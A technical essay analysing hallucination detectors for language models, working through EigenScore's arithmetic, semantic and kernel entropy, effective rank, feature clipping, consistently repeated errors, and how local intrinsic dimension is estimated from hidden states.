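In another published case, on the first Gulf War, counting "Iraq" and "iraq" as separate strings gives six strings, which matches the six eigenvalues. Capitalization probably also explains the second eigenvalue in the unclipped run of the wine question, because two of the ten "California," answers begin with a small c in the web version of the paper. The clipped run of that question is the only one that still doesn't fit this pattern.

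The sums of the eigenvalues are between 3.9 and 5.3, and all but one are above 4.5. Each sum is the total squared length of the ten vectors plus the ten small constants. As in the toy case with two answers, disagreement mostly changes how that total is split among the eigenvalues.

A geometric reading explains this better than entropy does. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), who propose *UMPIRE*, a related method for models that also process images, audio and video, describe the determinant of a Gram matrix as the squared volume that its vectors span. If the answers are added one at a time, each new vector multiplies the squared volume by its squared distance from the flat space that contains the origin and the earlier vectors. An exact repeat has a distance of zero, which α turns into a factor of roughly 0.001. The factor for a new string is far larger, often something like 0.1. On a logarithmic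 scale, the step from a repeat to a slight rewording is therefore much larger than the step from a slight rewording to a completely different answer.

EigenScore is thus close to a soft count of different wordings. The score is roughly −2.63 plus 0.2 for each different string after the first. This rule comes within 0.04 of the published score in nine of the eleven cases. The other two score higher than it predicts, the motor cortex question by 0.14 and the Alchemyst question by 0.22. The Alchemyst answers were mostly titles of different books, and the largest eigenvalue there is only about half of the total, so the distance between answers also affects the score somewhat. When the differences are tiny, the score can fall below the rule, as it does by 0.17 for the *Rules of Engagement* question, which has two tiny eigenvalues. The authors chose these examples, and all come from one model and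 one question set, so 0.2 per string is only a rough figure.

The same arithmetic limits what the published threshold of −1.74 can detect. For a given total, the product of the eigenvalues is largest when they are equal. If the total is 5.3, the highest in the table, four equal eigenvalues of about 1.32 and six at the floor give a score of −1.75, just below the threshold. Unless the vectors are longer than in any of these cases, EigenScore flags a question only if the model gives at least five different strings in ten tries, so it would not flag a model that gave four incompatible answers in nearly equal numbers.

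### Differences of wording and of meaning

Chen and colleagues also claim that measuring disagreement in embedding space solves the problem of semantic equivalence, in which answers with the same meaning are worded differently. If it did, differences in wording alone would add almost nothing to the score.

Asked ten times whom the United States won its independence from, the model answered "england" five times, "great britain" four times and "britain" once. These answers don't mean exactly the same thing, but the difference hardly matters here, and the paper treats the model's graded answer, "britain", as correct. The EigenScore is −2.23, compared with about −2.63 for ten identical answers, so differences in wording moved it 0.4 toward the threshold, a little under half of the way.

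EigenScore still accepts the answer, while the other four methods in the appendix (perplexity, length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and SelfCheckGPT) flag it as a hallucination. This is weaker support for the claim than it looks, because with three different strings and the same total, the score cannot rise above about −2.04 whatever the strings mean. EigenScore would also have accepted the answer if the model had said "france", "spain" and "britain".

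On the economics question, the model answered "substitute" seven times and "a substitute" three times, for an EigenScore of −2.40. On the singer question, it answered "freddie mercury" nine times and "claire torry" once, for a score of −2.38. The scores are nearly the same, although the first set of answers differs only by an article and the second names two different people.

The hidden states place a change of meaning much further away than a change of wording, but most of this difference is lost when the formula takes logarithms. When there are only two strings, the eigenvalues and the number of times each string occurs determine the angle between their vectors (again assuming vectors of equal length and an acute angle). The angle is about 23 degrees between "substitute" and "a substitute", and about 56 degrees between the two singers. If the model had named the two singers in the same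 proportions as the two versions of "substitute", seven to three, the score would have been about −2.35. Going from one string to two raises the score by more than 0.2, and making the second string a different person's name, rather than the same word with an article, adds only another 0.05.

Counting different wordings can still help detect hallucinations, because a model with no settled answer will usually give guesses that differ in wording as well as meaning. The scores in the table rise with real disagreement. But longer answers leave more room for differences in phrasing, so this kind of score is likely to rise with answer length.

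### Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy

Semantic entropy deals with wording first, using a model trained to recognise entailment to group the answers by meaning. The score is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of group c. The standard version calculates p_c from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. The discrete version uses each group's share of the samples, so anyone can calculate it from a printed list.

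Three of the published cases show how far semantic entropy can diverge from EigenScore. The semantic entropies below are based on grouping the answers by hand, and an entailment model might split some of the groups. The last column gives effective rank, another measure of spread, calculated from the published eigenvalues after removing α.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | EigenScore | Discrete semantic entropy | Effective rank |
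|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Gig in the Sky" (with clipping) | Mercury nine times, Torry once | −2.38 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| End of Mass in Latin | 1969 nine times in five wordings, 1965 once | −1.59 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| "I will not go quietly" | five different people in six strings | −1.61 | 1.47 | 4.3 |

The Latin Mass question has the same semantic entropy as the singer question, since both have one dissenting answer in ten. Its EigenScore is 0.79 higher and lies on the other side of the threshold. It is even slightly higher than the score for the question where the model named Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams, Robert F. Kennedy and Dwight Eisenhower. The order of those two depends on α: with α at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the question with five people moves ahead, at −0.62 against −0.64. (In the Latin Mass case the high score happened to help, because 1969 was marked wrong. The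 reference answer was "from 1967 onwards".)

Sorting answers into groups has a weakness of its own, because an answer either belongs to a group or doesn't. "England" and "great britain" must count as the same or as completely different. Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps degrees of similarity. As *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* summarises it, the method replaces the groups with a graph of entailment links between answers. A function of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which answers have links and how strong the links are, turns this graph into a table of similarities. After scaling the table so that its eigenvalues μᵢ add up to 1, the score is

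H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

Like EigenScore, this formula uses eigenvalues, but small eigenvalues affect the two scores very differently. As an eigenvalue μ shrinks towards zero, μ log μ also goes to zero, while log μ goes to minus infinity. An almost identical answer therefore adds almost nothing to kernel language entropy, but in EigenScore it raises one term noticeably above −3. Kernel language entropy also takes its similarities from an entailment model instead of hidden states, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the model that gave the answers.

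### Effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. It is a whole number, and a tiny difference between two answers raises it by one. Effective rank, a measure from signal processing that Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, is a smoother version. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, use it to detect hallucinations. Their method puts the last-token embeddings of the sampled answers side by side in a matrix and calculates its singular values σᵢ, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matching Gram matrix. The score is then

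effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_m)

Ten identical answers give 1, and ten perpendicular vectors of equal length give 10. The method can also combine several layers for each answer, and m is then the number of answers times the number of layers.

Multiplying all the hidden states by a constant doesn't change the effective rank, because each pᵢ is a share of the total. Effective rank also doesn't need α, since a singular value of zero contributes zero. These are advantages over EigenScore, whose ranking of questions can change with the scale of the matrix. For the iron question, with its seven strings, the published eigenvalues give an effective rank of about 5.0.

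Wang and colleagues interpret the result as the effective number of semantic categories among the answers. The Latin Mass case suggests that this interpretation is too generous, because ten answers with two different dates score 4.2, nearly the same as ten answers that name five people. (These figures use eigenvalues taken after the subtraction by J_d, a step Wang and colleagues don't include, but removing one direction out of 4,096 should change them very little.) Effective rank gives slight differences less weight than EigenScore does, but it still depends on wording. Unsurprisingly, the two scores' AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other in all twelve of Wang and colleagues' main comparisons.

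### Volume with probabilities, and volume within one answer

UMPIRE keeps the log-determinant but doesn't ask it to serve as an entropy. Lau and colleagues scale each answer's embedding to length 1 and calculate

V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (a/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ)

where k is the number of answers, the rows of Φ are their embeddings, ε is a small constant with the same job as α in EigenScore, pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to answer i, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The volume term is half of an EigenScore for unit-length vectors, without J_d. The other term estimates quadratic entropy, the chance that two independently drawn answers differ. It comes directly from the model's probabilities, with no Gaussian assumption, though it too counts two wordings of one answer as different. Lau and colleagues want the volume term to make up for this by separating differences of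 meaning from differences of wording. They take the embedding from the last layer, at the token that marks the end of the answer, so the angles calculated above for LLaMA-7B's middle layer don't show how well this works.

The closest formula to EigenScore's belongs to a method with a different purpose. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, presented in 2024, calculate a log-determinant from a single answer. They run the question and the finished answer through a model once and collect the hidden states of all m tokens at one layer as the columns of a matrix H. Their hidden score is

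hidden score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

with σᵢ the singular values of H. There is no centering and no floor constant. Repeated words rarely cause trouble, because the same word at two places in a text has two different contexts and so two different hidden states.

EigenScore measures how far several answers lie from each other, while the hidden score measures how varied the tokens are within one text. Sriramanan and colleagues stress that the hidden score therefore evaluates the particular answer a user receives, not a whole set of samples. It could differ between two answers to the same question, and a model that repeats a mistake ten times doesn't necessarily get the minimum hidden score, as it would with EigenScore. Because the hidden score needs only the finished text, it can also be computed with a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

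However, the hidden score includes the question. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, so the question's tokens add the same amount to the log-determinant whatever the answer is. Dividing by m averages the answer's tokens with the question's, so when a short answer follows a long passage, the hidden score mostly reflects the passage.

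## Wrong answers that the model repeats consistently

In practice, no EigenScore threshold can separate "the detroit red wings", which was wrong, from "electors", which was right, because LLaMA-7B repeated each of them every time and both score −2.63. (Before rounding, the scores differ by about 0.003, but only because one hidden state is slightly longer than the other.)

The other measures that Chen and colleagues list for these two questions don't distinguish the wrong answer from the right one either. Lexical similarity is 1.0 for both, and the SelfCheckGPT score is 0 for both. Perplexity, which doesn't depend on resampling, is 0.366 for the wrong answer and 0.361 for the right one, so the model gave the two answers about the same probability.

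Some repeated errors are partly due to the sampling settings. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. Ten samples would all be wrong about 11% of the time. EigenScore's usual temperature of 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 94%, so all ten would be wrong about 55% of the time.

### Feature clipping

Chen and colleagues knew about this limitation and added feature clipping to reduce it. The idea comes from out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still label a truck as one or the other, often with high confidence. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a hallucination. In 2021, Sun, Guo and Li proposed reducing unusually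 large activations to make classifiers less overconfident. Chen and colleagues found many extreme activations in LLaMA-7B's penultimate layer and suggested that these activations make overconfident, repeated answers more likely.

The program keeps a memory bank of 3,000 token embeddings from that layer, adding new ones and dropping old ones as the model runs. For each neuron (one coordinate of the embedding), it finds the cut-offs for the top 0.2% and the bottom 0.2% of the stored values, which is about six values at each end. It then applies

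FC(h) = min(max(h, h_min), h_max)

to each new activation h. If a neuron's cut-offs are −1.5 and 2, an activation of 7 becomes 2, and an activation of 0.3 stays as it is.

Clipping acts on the penultimate layer, which comes after the middle layer where EigenScore takes its embeddings, so it doesn't change the embedding of any given answer. It changes the next-token probabilities, so it can affect EigenScore only by changing which answers the model samples, usually by making them more varied. A higher temperature also makes the answers more varied, and the published ablations don't compare it with clipping.

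Chen and colleagues tested clipping with LLaMA-7B and OPT-6.7B on CoQA and Natural Questions, using EigenScore, lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy. Clipping raised AUROC slightly in all twelve comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.018, with gains of 0.006 to 0.012 for EigenScore. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't measure how many repeated errors clipping caught.

The gains from clipping also depend on how the program chooses the cut-offs. Without clipping, EigenScore's AUROC with LLaMA-7B was 0.793 on CoQA and 0.759 on Natural Questions. Cut-offs based on only the current input lowered these scores to 0.781 and 0.748. Fixed cut-offs from an earlier batch of inputs raised the CoQA score to 0.799 but lowered the Natural Questions score to 0.753. Only cut-offs from the memory bank improved the scores on both datasets.

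### The "freddie mercury" example

Chen and colleagues use four examples, all marked wrong, to link extreme activations to repeated errors. LLaMA-7B had an average of 15 extreme activations when it said ten times that Freddie Mercury sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky". The average was 13 when it answered "California" every time to a question about wine-producing states. The averages were 2 and 3 for questions about *Rules of Engagement* and the first Gulf War, where its answers varied.

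This is suggestive, but the four cases were hand-picked and include no answers marked right, so they can't establish how often the pattern holds. If "electors" came with just as many extreme activations, the count would indicate confidence rather than error. If the counts use the same cut-offs as clipping, the average token should have about 16 extreme activations (0.4% of 4,096), which would make a count of 15 ordinary and a count of 2 or 3 unusually low.

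Three further examples compare the samples before and after clipping. In each, the model gave the same answer all ten times before clipping, apart from differences in capitalisation.

| Question | Before clipping | EigenScore | After clipping | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"? | Freddie Mercury | −2.63 | Mercury nine times, Torry once | −2.38 |
| What are the top five wine-producing states? | California | −2.42 | California five times, Washington and New York twice each, Michigan once | −1.32 |
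| Who are you in *Assassin's Creed 4*? | Edward Kenway | −2.67 | Kenway and Connor four times each, Alexander Hamilton and Ezio once each | −1.68 |

With the threshold at −1.74, clipping flags two of the three answers marked wrong, but it is doubtful that either is an error. Edward Kenway is the hero of *Assassin's Creed 4*, and the answer was marked wrong only because the reference answer is "third-person perspective". California is by far the largest wine producer in the United States, although the reference answer is "Washington". The score for the one clear mistake, Freddie Mercury, barely changes with clipping and stays well below the threshold. In these examples, clipping made the model less consistent mainly on questions it had answered correctly.

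### How common repeated errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent only if the model's most probable answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 are all wrong and have the same meaning. They counted such errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the errors. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may not continue in the much stronger models released since.

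A looser definition gives high percentages even for small models. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) drew three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three wrong answers roughly matched. By this definition, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B repeated 59% to 77% of their errors, depending on the question set. The study also covered two diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. LLaDA repeated 65% to 77% of its errors, but Dream repeated only 16% to 30%.

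Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on the same 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its error on 248 of them, and Dream repeated its own error on only 67 of those 248. Tan and colleagues found even less overlap under their strict definition, which also required both models to give the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

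How often a model repeats the same wrong answer also depends on the type of question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compares answers across differently worded prompts. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted whatever the prompt, as expected, since the benchmark is built around common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, a much larger share of errors looked like random guesses. A score based on disagreement between answers could therefore detect a larger share of the errors on Med-HALT.

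It would be natural to assume that a model repeats an error because it never learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that this is often not the case. They picked questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these new errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. (This isn't a share of all errors, because the study left out questions that the model couldn't answer in the first place.)

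Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made the problem worse. About 20% of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about the same share of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Resampling with the same prompt would miss many such errors, but rewording the question might reveal them. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that uncertainty detectors averaged only 0.43 on errors that some rewording corrected.

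*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) also concludes that larger models more often go wrong on things they know. In its tests with Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer already had substantial probability in 16% to 47% of the errors by instruction-tuned models, and the share rose with size. EigenScore may still detect some of these errors, because the correct answer may turn up in some of the ten samples, although a temperature of 0.5 makes that less likely.

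### How detectors do on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages of their published AUROCs over the four models and two question sets. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is true.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
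|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Trained probe, tested on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Trained probe, tested on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy is the best untrained method on inconsistent errors, but it does worse than guessing on self-consistent ones, scoring below 0.5. The wrong answers in this test always agree with each other, while some of the right answers come from questions where the samples vary. Right answers therefore have slightly higher entropy on average, which the method treats as a sign of error.

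Testing a detector that measures consistency on errors selected for their consistency is partly circular, because the detector is bound to fail on them. Darshan and colleagues make this point about their own results, in which a simple disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on the rest. They then kept the same two groups of errors but measured the spread of the answers' embeddings from a separate sentence model. The AUROC gap between the groups shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and question set. This evidence is only partly independent, since the embeddings come from the same three answers that defined the groups.

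The problem still matters to users despite the circularity, because the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for repeated errors and other errors, weighted by how common each kind is. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, 77.4% of errors were repeated, with an AUROC of 0.506, and the rest had an AUROC of 0.963. The weighted average is 0.61, which is the overall figure that Darshan and colleagues report. Using the averages for semantic entropy in the table, a model's overall AUROC would be about 0.80 if a fifth of its errors were self-consistent, and about 0.63 if three fifths were. A larger model that makes fewer inconsistent errors could therefore be more accurate and still have errors that are harder to detect from disagreement.

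Tan and colleagues did not test EigenScore, but Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) did in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. They sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and kept only questions whose answers were highly consistent in meaning. This filter applies to right answers as well as wrong ones, which makes their test fairer in one respect.

| Model | Question set | EigenScore, all questions | EigenScore, consistent questions |
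|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.671 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.681 | 0.600 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.678 | 0.578 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.723 | 0.669 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.678 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.697 | 0.757 |

EigenScore did worse on the consistent questions in five of the six cases. It still stayed above 0.5, probably because "highly consistent" answers are not all identical, and wrong answers still vary a little more than right ones. The rise to 0.757 on Natural Questions is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that methods of this kind fundamentally fail on such errors.

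### Scores that do not depend on resampling

A detector that needs only one answer can still miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Liu and colleagues adapted two scores from out-of-distribution detection, one of which measures how far a hidden state is from the point where the model would choose a different token. This score reached an AUROC of 0.692 on commonsense questions with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.632 for perplexity. But a large distance counts as a sign that the answer is right, so the score would probably miss an error that the model makes with confidence.

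Trained probes, which don't have to rely on uncertainty, did best in the tests by Tan and colleagues. They averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors, which shows that the last token's hidden state often differs between a repeated error and a right answer. Their average fell to 0.75 on a different question set, which suggests that part of what they learn is specific to the questions. In the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a probe-based method also outperformed existing ways of reducing confident errors on questions the model can answer. *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations* (2026) gives these errors a separate metric because methods that do well on average can fail disproportionately on them.

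Different models rarely make the same errors, so Tan and colleagues also ran each finished answer through a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes raised the average score on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on a different question set. Some of this gain probably comes from the second model containing more knowledge. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. But even second models with only 3 billion parameters brought the combined score to 0.836 and 0.845. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that comparison with external evidence is the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge.

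Liew and colleagues propose a score that needs neither labels nor repeated answers. It starts from the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make its answer more probable. The program calculates this gradient g for the main name in the answer, using only the weights of the last layer. It then adds random noise to the question's input vectors and calculates a second gradient, g′. The score is

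S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

so it is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction. The hypothesis is that a fact learned from many contexts survives small disturbances, while a memorised error is more brittle.

On the consistent questions, this score reached 0.698 to 0.782 and outperformed every other method in all six cases. It beat the next best method by about 0.12 on SQuAD for both models, but by only 0.005 on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B. The method needs access to gradients and works only for answers that contain a recognisable name. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare facts, which a model may have memorised from a few examples.

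LID could give "electors" and "the detroit red wings" different scores, because it depends on where each answer's hidden state lies among those of other answers. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Liew and colleagues tested it on repeated errors. The probe results are mildly encouraging, since LID also uses the last token's hidden state. But a probe learns from labelled answers which directions in that state matter, while LID can detect a repeated error only if the hidden states around it happen to vary in more directions than those around a right answer.

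## How local intrinsic dimension is estimated and used on answers

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. A sheet of paper curled into a loose roll no longer fits in a flat plane, but its intrinsic dimension is still two, because any point on it can be located by its distance along the sheet and its distance across.

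A rolled-up sheet is two-dimensional, but the covariance matrix of points on it has three sizeable eigenvalues because the points vary in length, width and height. Most estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use small neighbourhoods, where the sheet is nearly flat. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 2.1 from 1,000 points scattered over such a roll. They also estimated a dimension of 4.3 for 698 pictures of an artificial face, in which only the lighting and the direction of the face (up or down, left or right) changed. Each picture has 64 × 64 pixels, so it is a point with 4,096 coordinates, as many as a hidden state in Llama-2-7B.

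A set's dimension can differ from one part to another. For example, a balloon on a string is two-dimensional on the rubber and one-dimensional along the string. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the dimension near one chosen point, so it can serve as a score for a single answer.

### Counting neighbours as the radius grows

Pick a point on a long thread of evenly spaced points and count its neighbours within one centimetre. Within two centimetres there will be twice as many. On a sheet, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, and in a solid block eight times as many. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so two balls around the same point with radii r₁ and r₂ and volumes V₁ and V₂ give

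d = log(V₂/V₁) / log(r₂/r₁)

For the sheet, this is log 4 / log 2 = 2. With data, the number of points inside each ball stands in for its volume. Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *SupLID*, a paper on spotting unfamiliar objects in road scenes, give the continuous version of the definition. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the chosen one, then

LID = the limit of r F′(r) / F(r) as r shrinks to zero

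If F(r) is proportional to r², for example, the ratio is exactly 2 at every radius. The ratio doesn't have to be a whole number, and for real data it usually isn't.

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is defined in the limit of zero distance, which no real dataset reaches because even the nearest neighbour lies some distance away. The estimate therefore depends on how densely the data fill the space. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, their estimate was 2. It rose when they used more, because the neighbours were then so close that noise made up much of the distance between them. An answer's LID likewise depends not only on its own hidden state but also on which other answers surround it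 and how many there are.

### The Levina–Bickel estimator

Levina and Bickel published the most widely used estimator in 2004. It treats the neighbours of a point as a Poisson process, the standard model for things that land independently at a constant average rate, like raindrops on a pavement. The central assumption is that the density of points, ρ, is constant inside a small ball around the chosen point. If the local dimension is m, and V is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1, the expected number of neighbours within distance t is ρVtᵐ. As the radius grows, new neighbours therefore appear at the rate

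λ(t) = ρ V m tᵐ⁻¹

Suppose a ball of radius R contains N neighbours, at distances T₁ to T_N. The log-likelihood measures how well a given m and ρ account for these distances. For a Poisson process it is the sum of log λ at the observed distances, minus the expected number of neighbours:

L = N log(ρVm) + (m − 1)(log T₁ + … + log T_N) − ρVRᵐ

For any m, the best value of ρ makes the expected number of neighbours, ρVRᵐ, equal to the observed number, N. Putting this back into L leaves

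L = N log m − m [log(R/T₁) + … + log(R/T_N)] + terms without m

This expression is highest where its derivative with respect to m is zero, which happens when N/m equals the sum in square brackets. The estimate of m is therefore N divided by that sum. It does not depend on the density of points, provided that the density is the same throughout the neighbourhood.

It is usually easier to fix the number of neighbours, k, than the radius. R then becomes the distance to the k-th neighbour. That neighbour's own term is log 1, or zero, so the formula leaves it out and averages over the other k − 1:

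LID = 1 / { [log(T_k/T₁) + … + log(T_k/T_{k−1})] / (k − 1) }

The estimate is the inverse of an average log ratio, using natural logarithms. It is high when all the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance.

Four neighbours are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Distances to the four neighbours | Log ratios | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.386, 0.693, 0.288 | 0.789 | 1.3 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | 0.163, 0.105, 0.051 | 0.106 | 9.4 |

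When the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, their number grows in proportion to the radius, much as it would along a line, so the estimate is close to 1. When the distances run from 3.4 to 4.0, all four neighbours are near the surface of the ball. This pattern is typical of high dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 9.4 dimensions, a ball of radius 3.4 has only about 22% of the volume of a ball of radius 4.

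LID depends only on the ratios between the neighbours' distances. Neighbours at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40 would also give 1.3, so multiplying all the hidden states by a constant doesn't change LID, although it can change how EigenScore ranks questions. Some versions of the formula divide by k or k − 2 instead of k − 1. With a fixed number of neighbours, this multiplies every score by the same factor, so AUROC doesn't change.

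An estimate from four neighbours is too noisy to be more than an illustration. If the assumptions hold, the variance of the estimate is about m²/(k − 3), where m is the dimension and k is the number of neighbours. The standard deviation is therefore as large as the dimension with four neighbours, about a quarter of it with 20, and under 5% of it with 500. Levina and Bickel used between 10 and 20 neighbours and averaged the results over every point in the dataset, which removed most of the noise. A hallucination detector can't do this because it needs a separate estimate for each answer. It has to use many more neighbours, which makes the density much less likely to be constant across the ball that contains them.

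### The GeoMLE correction

Levina and Bickel found that their estimator underestimates the dimension when the true dimension is high. A small ball in a high-dimensional space contains few points unless the dataset is enormous, so the ball must be large to reach the k-th neighbour, and the data inside it are neither flat nor evenly spread. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019) reports a Levina–Bickel estimate of 27 for 1,000 points from a 50-dimensional normal distribution.

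Their correction, GeoMLE, uses the fact that the distortion should vanish as the ball shrinks. It calculates the Levina–Bickel estimate for a range of neighbourhood sizes and extrapolates to a radius of zero. Suppose the estimates at radii of 2, 3 and 4 are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0. A straight line through them reaches 10.0 at radius zero, and 10.0 is the corrected estimate. In their experiments, Gomtsyan and colleagues fit a quadratic curve instead of a line:

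estimate with k neighbours = m + c₁T_k + c₂T_k² + error

Here T_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour, c₁ and c₂ describe the distortion, and m is the reported dimension. Because estimates from few neighbours are noisy, the program resamples the original dataset many times with replacement and repeats the calculation on each sample. It then averages the results for each neighbourhood size, giving less weight to sizes at which they vary a lot.

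GeoMLE gave 50.0 for the 50-dimensional normal distribution. It also handled uneven density better, giving 4.9 for a five-dimensional sphere with unevenly scattered points, where the uncorrected method gave 4.6. But extrapolation can overshoot. For the two-dimensional rolled sheet, GeoMLE gave 2.6, while the uncorrected method gave 2.0.

### TwoNN

Facco and colleagues deal with uneven density differently. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point, so the density needs to be constant only as far as the second one. If it is, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. Let μ be the second distance divided by the first. For μ to exceed some value x, the nearest neighbour must lie within 1/x of the ball's radius, and that inner region holds a fraction x⁻ᵈ of the volume. So

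P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

On a flat sheet, half of the points should have a ratio above 1.41. In ten dimensions, half should have a ratio above 1.07.

TwoNN calculates the ratio μ for every point in the dataset and finds the dimension d that best fits all the ratios. It plots −log P against log μ, where P is the share of points with a larger ratio, and takes the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as d. A few points with very large ratios can distort the fit, so the method drops the 10% of points with the largest ratios. With 2,500 points, it estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a rolled sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube.

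A single point's ratio is weak evidence of the dimension around it, so TwoNN needs the whole dataset and gives one estimate for all of it, which makes it unsuitable for scoring individual answers. Yin and colleagues chose the Levina–Bickel formula because it works for one point at a time, and used TwoNN only as a check.

### Accuracy on data of known dimension

Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial data with 4,096 coordinates and a known intrinsic dimension, using 1,000 points each time.

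| Data | True dimension | TwoNN | Levina–Bickel | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| Normal distribution | 20 | 17.54 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
| Normal distribution with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 15.72 | 22.36 |

GeoMLE is described as generally the most accurate method, but it came closest in only two of the four rows, and TwoNN was slightly ahead in the other two. An older method based on nearest-neighbour graphs did far worse, with estimates between 2 and 9.

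More recent tests found similar results at low dimensions and much worse ones at high dimensions. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 points and 50 neighbours. The Levina–Bickel estimates were off by an average of 3.2 on a 16-dimensional sphere and 79 on a curved 128-dimensional surface. TwoNN's errors were 4.0 and 83. Doubling the number of neighbours to 100 made the Levina–Bickel estimates worse on four of the five shapes.

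Yin and colleagues report average LIDs between about 9 and 17 for answers' hidden states, a range in which these methods are off by a few dimensions. They argue that such errors don't matter for detecting hallucinations, because detection only requires comparing answers with each other. This is reasonable if the bias is about the same for right and wrong answers. But if wrong answers tend to lie in regions where the density changes more quickly, part of any difference in estimated LID could come from the estimator's error instead of the dimension. The score would be just as useful for detection, but it would not be a measure of dimension alone.

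### From a hidden state to a score

Yin and colleagues presented their method at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They tested both the uncorrected formula, which they called LID-MLE, and the corrected one, LID-GeoMLE.

The model answers each question in the dataset once, and the program saves the hidden state of each answer's last token. To score the answer to "Who directed The Cable Guy?", for example, the program measures the straight-line distance from that answer's hidden state to those of the other 1,999 answers, then puts the 500 shortest distances into the formula. A high result counts as a sign of a wrong answer. The reasoning is that true text has a simpler structure, while a made-up continuation mixes the patterns of human writing in the prompt with the model's own.

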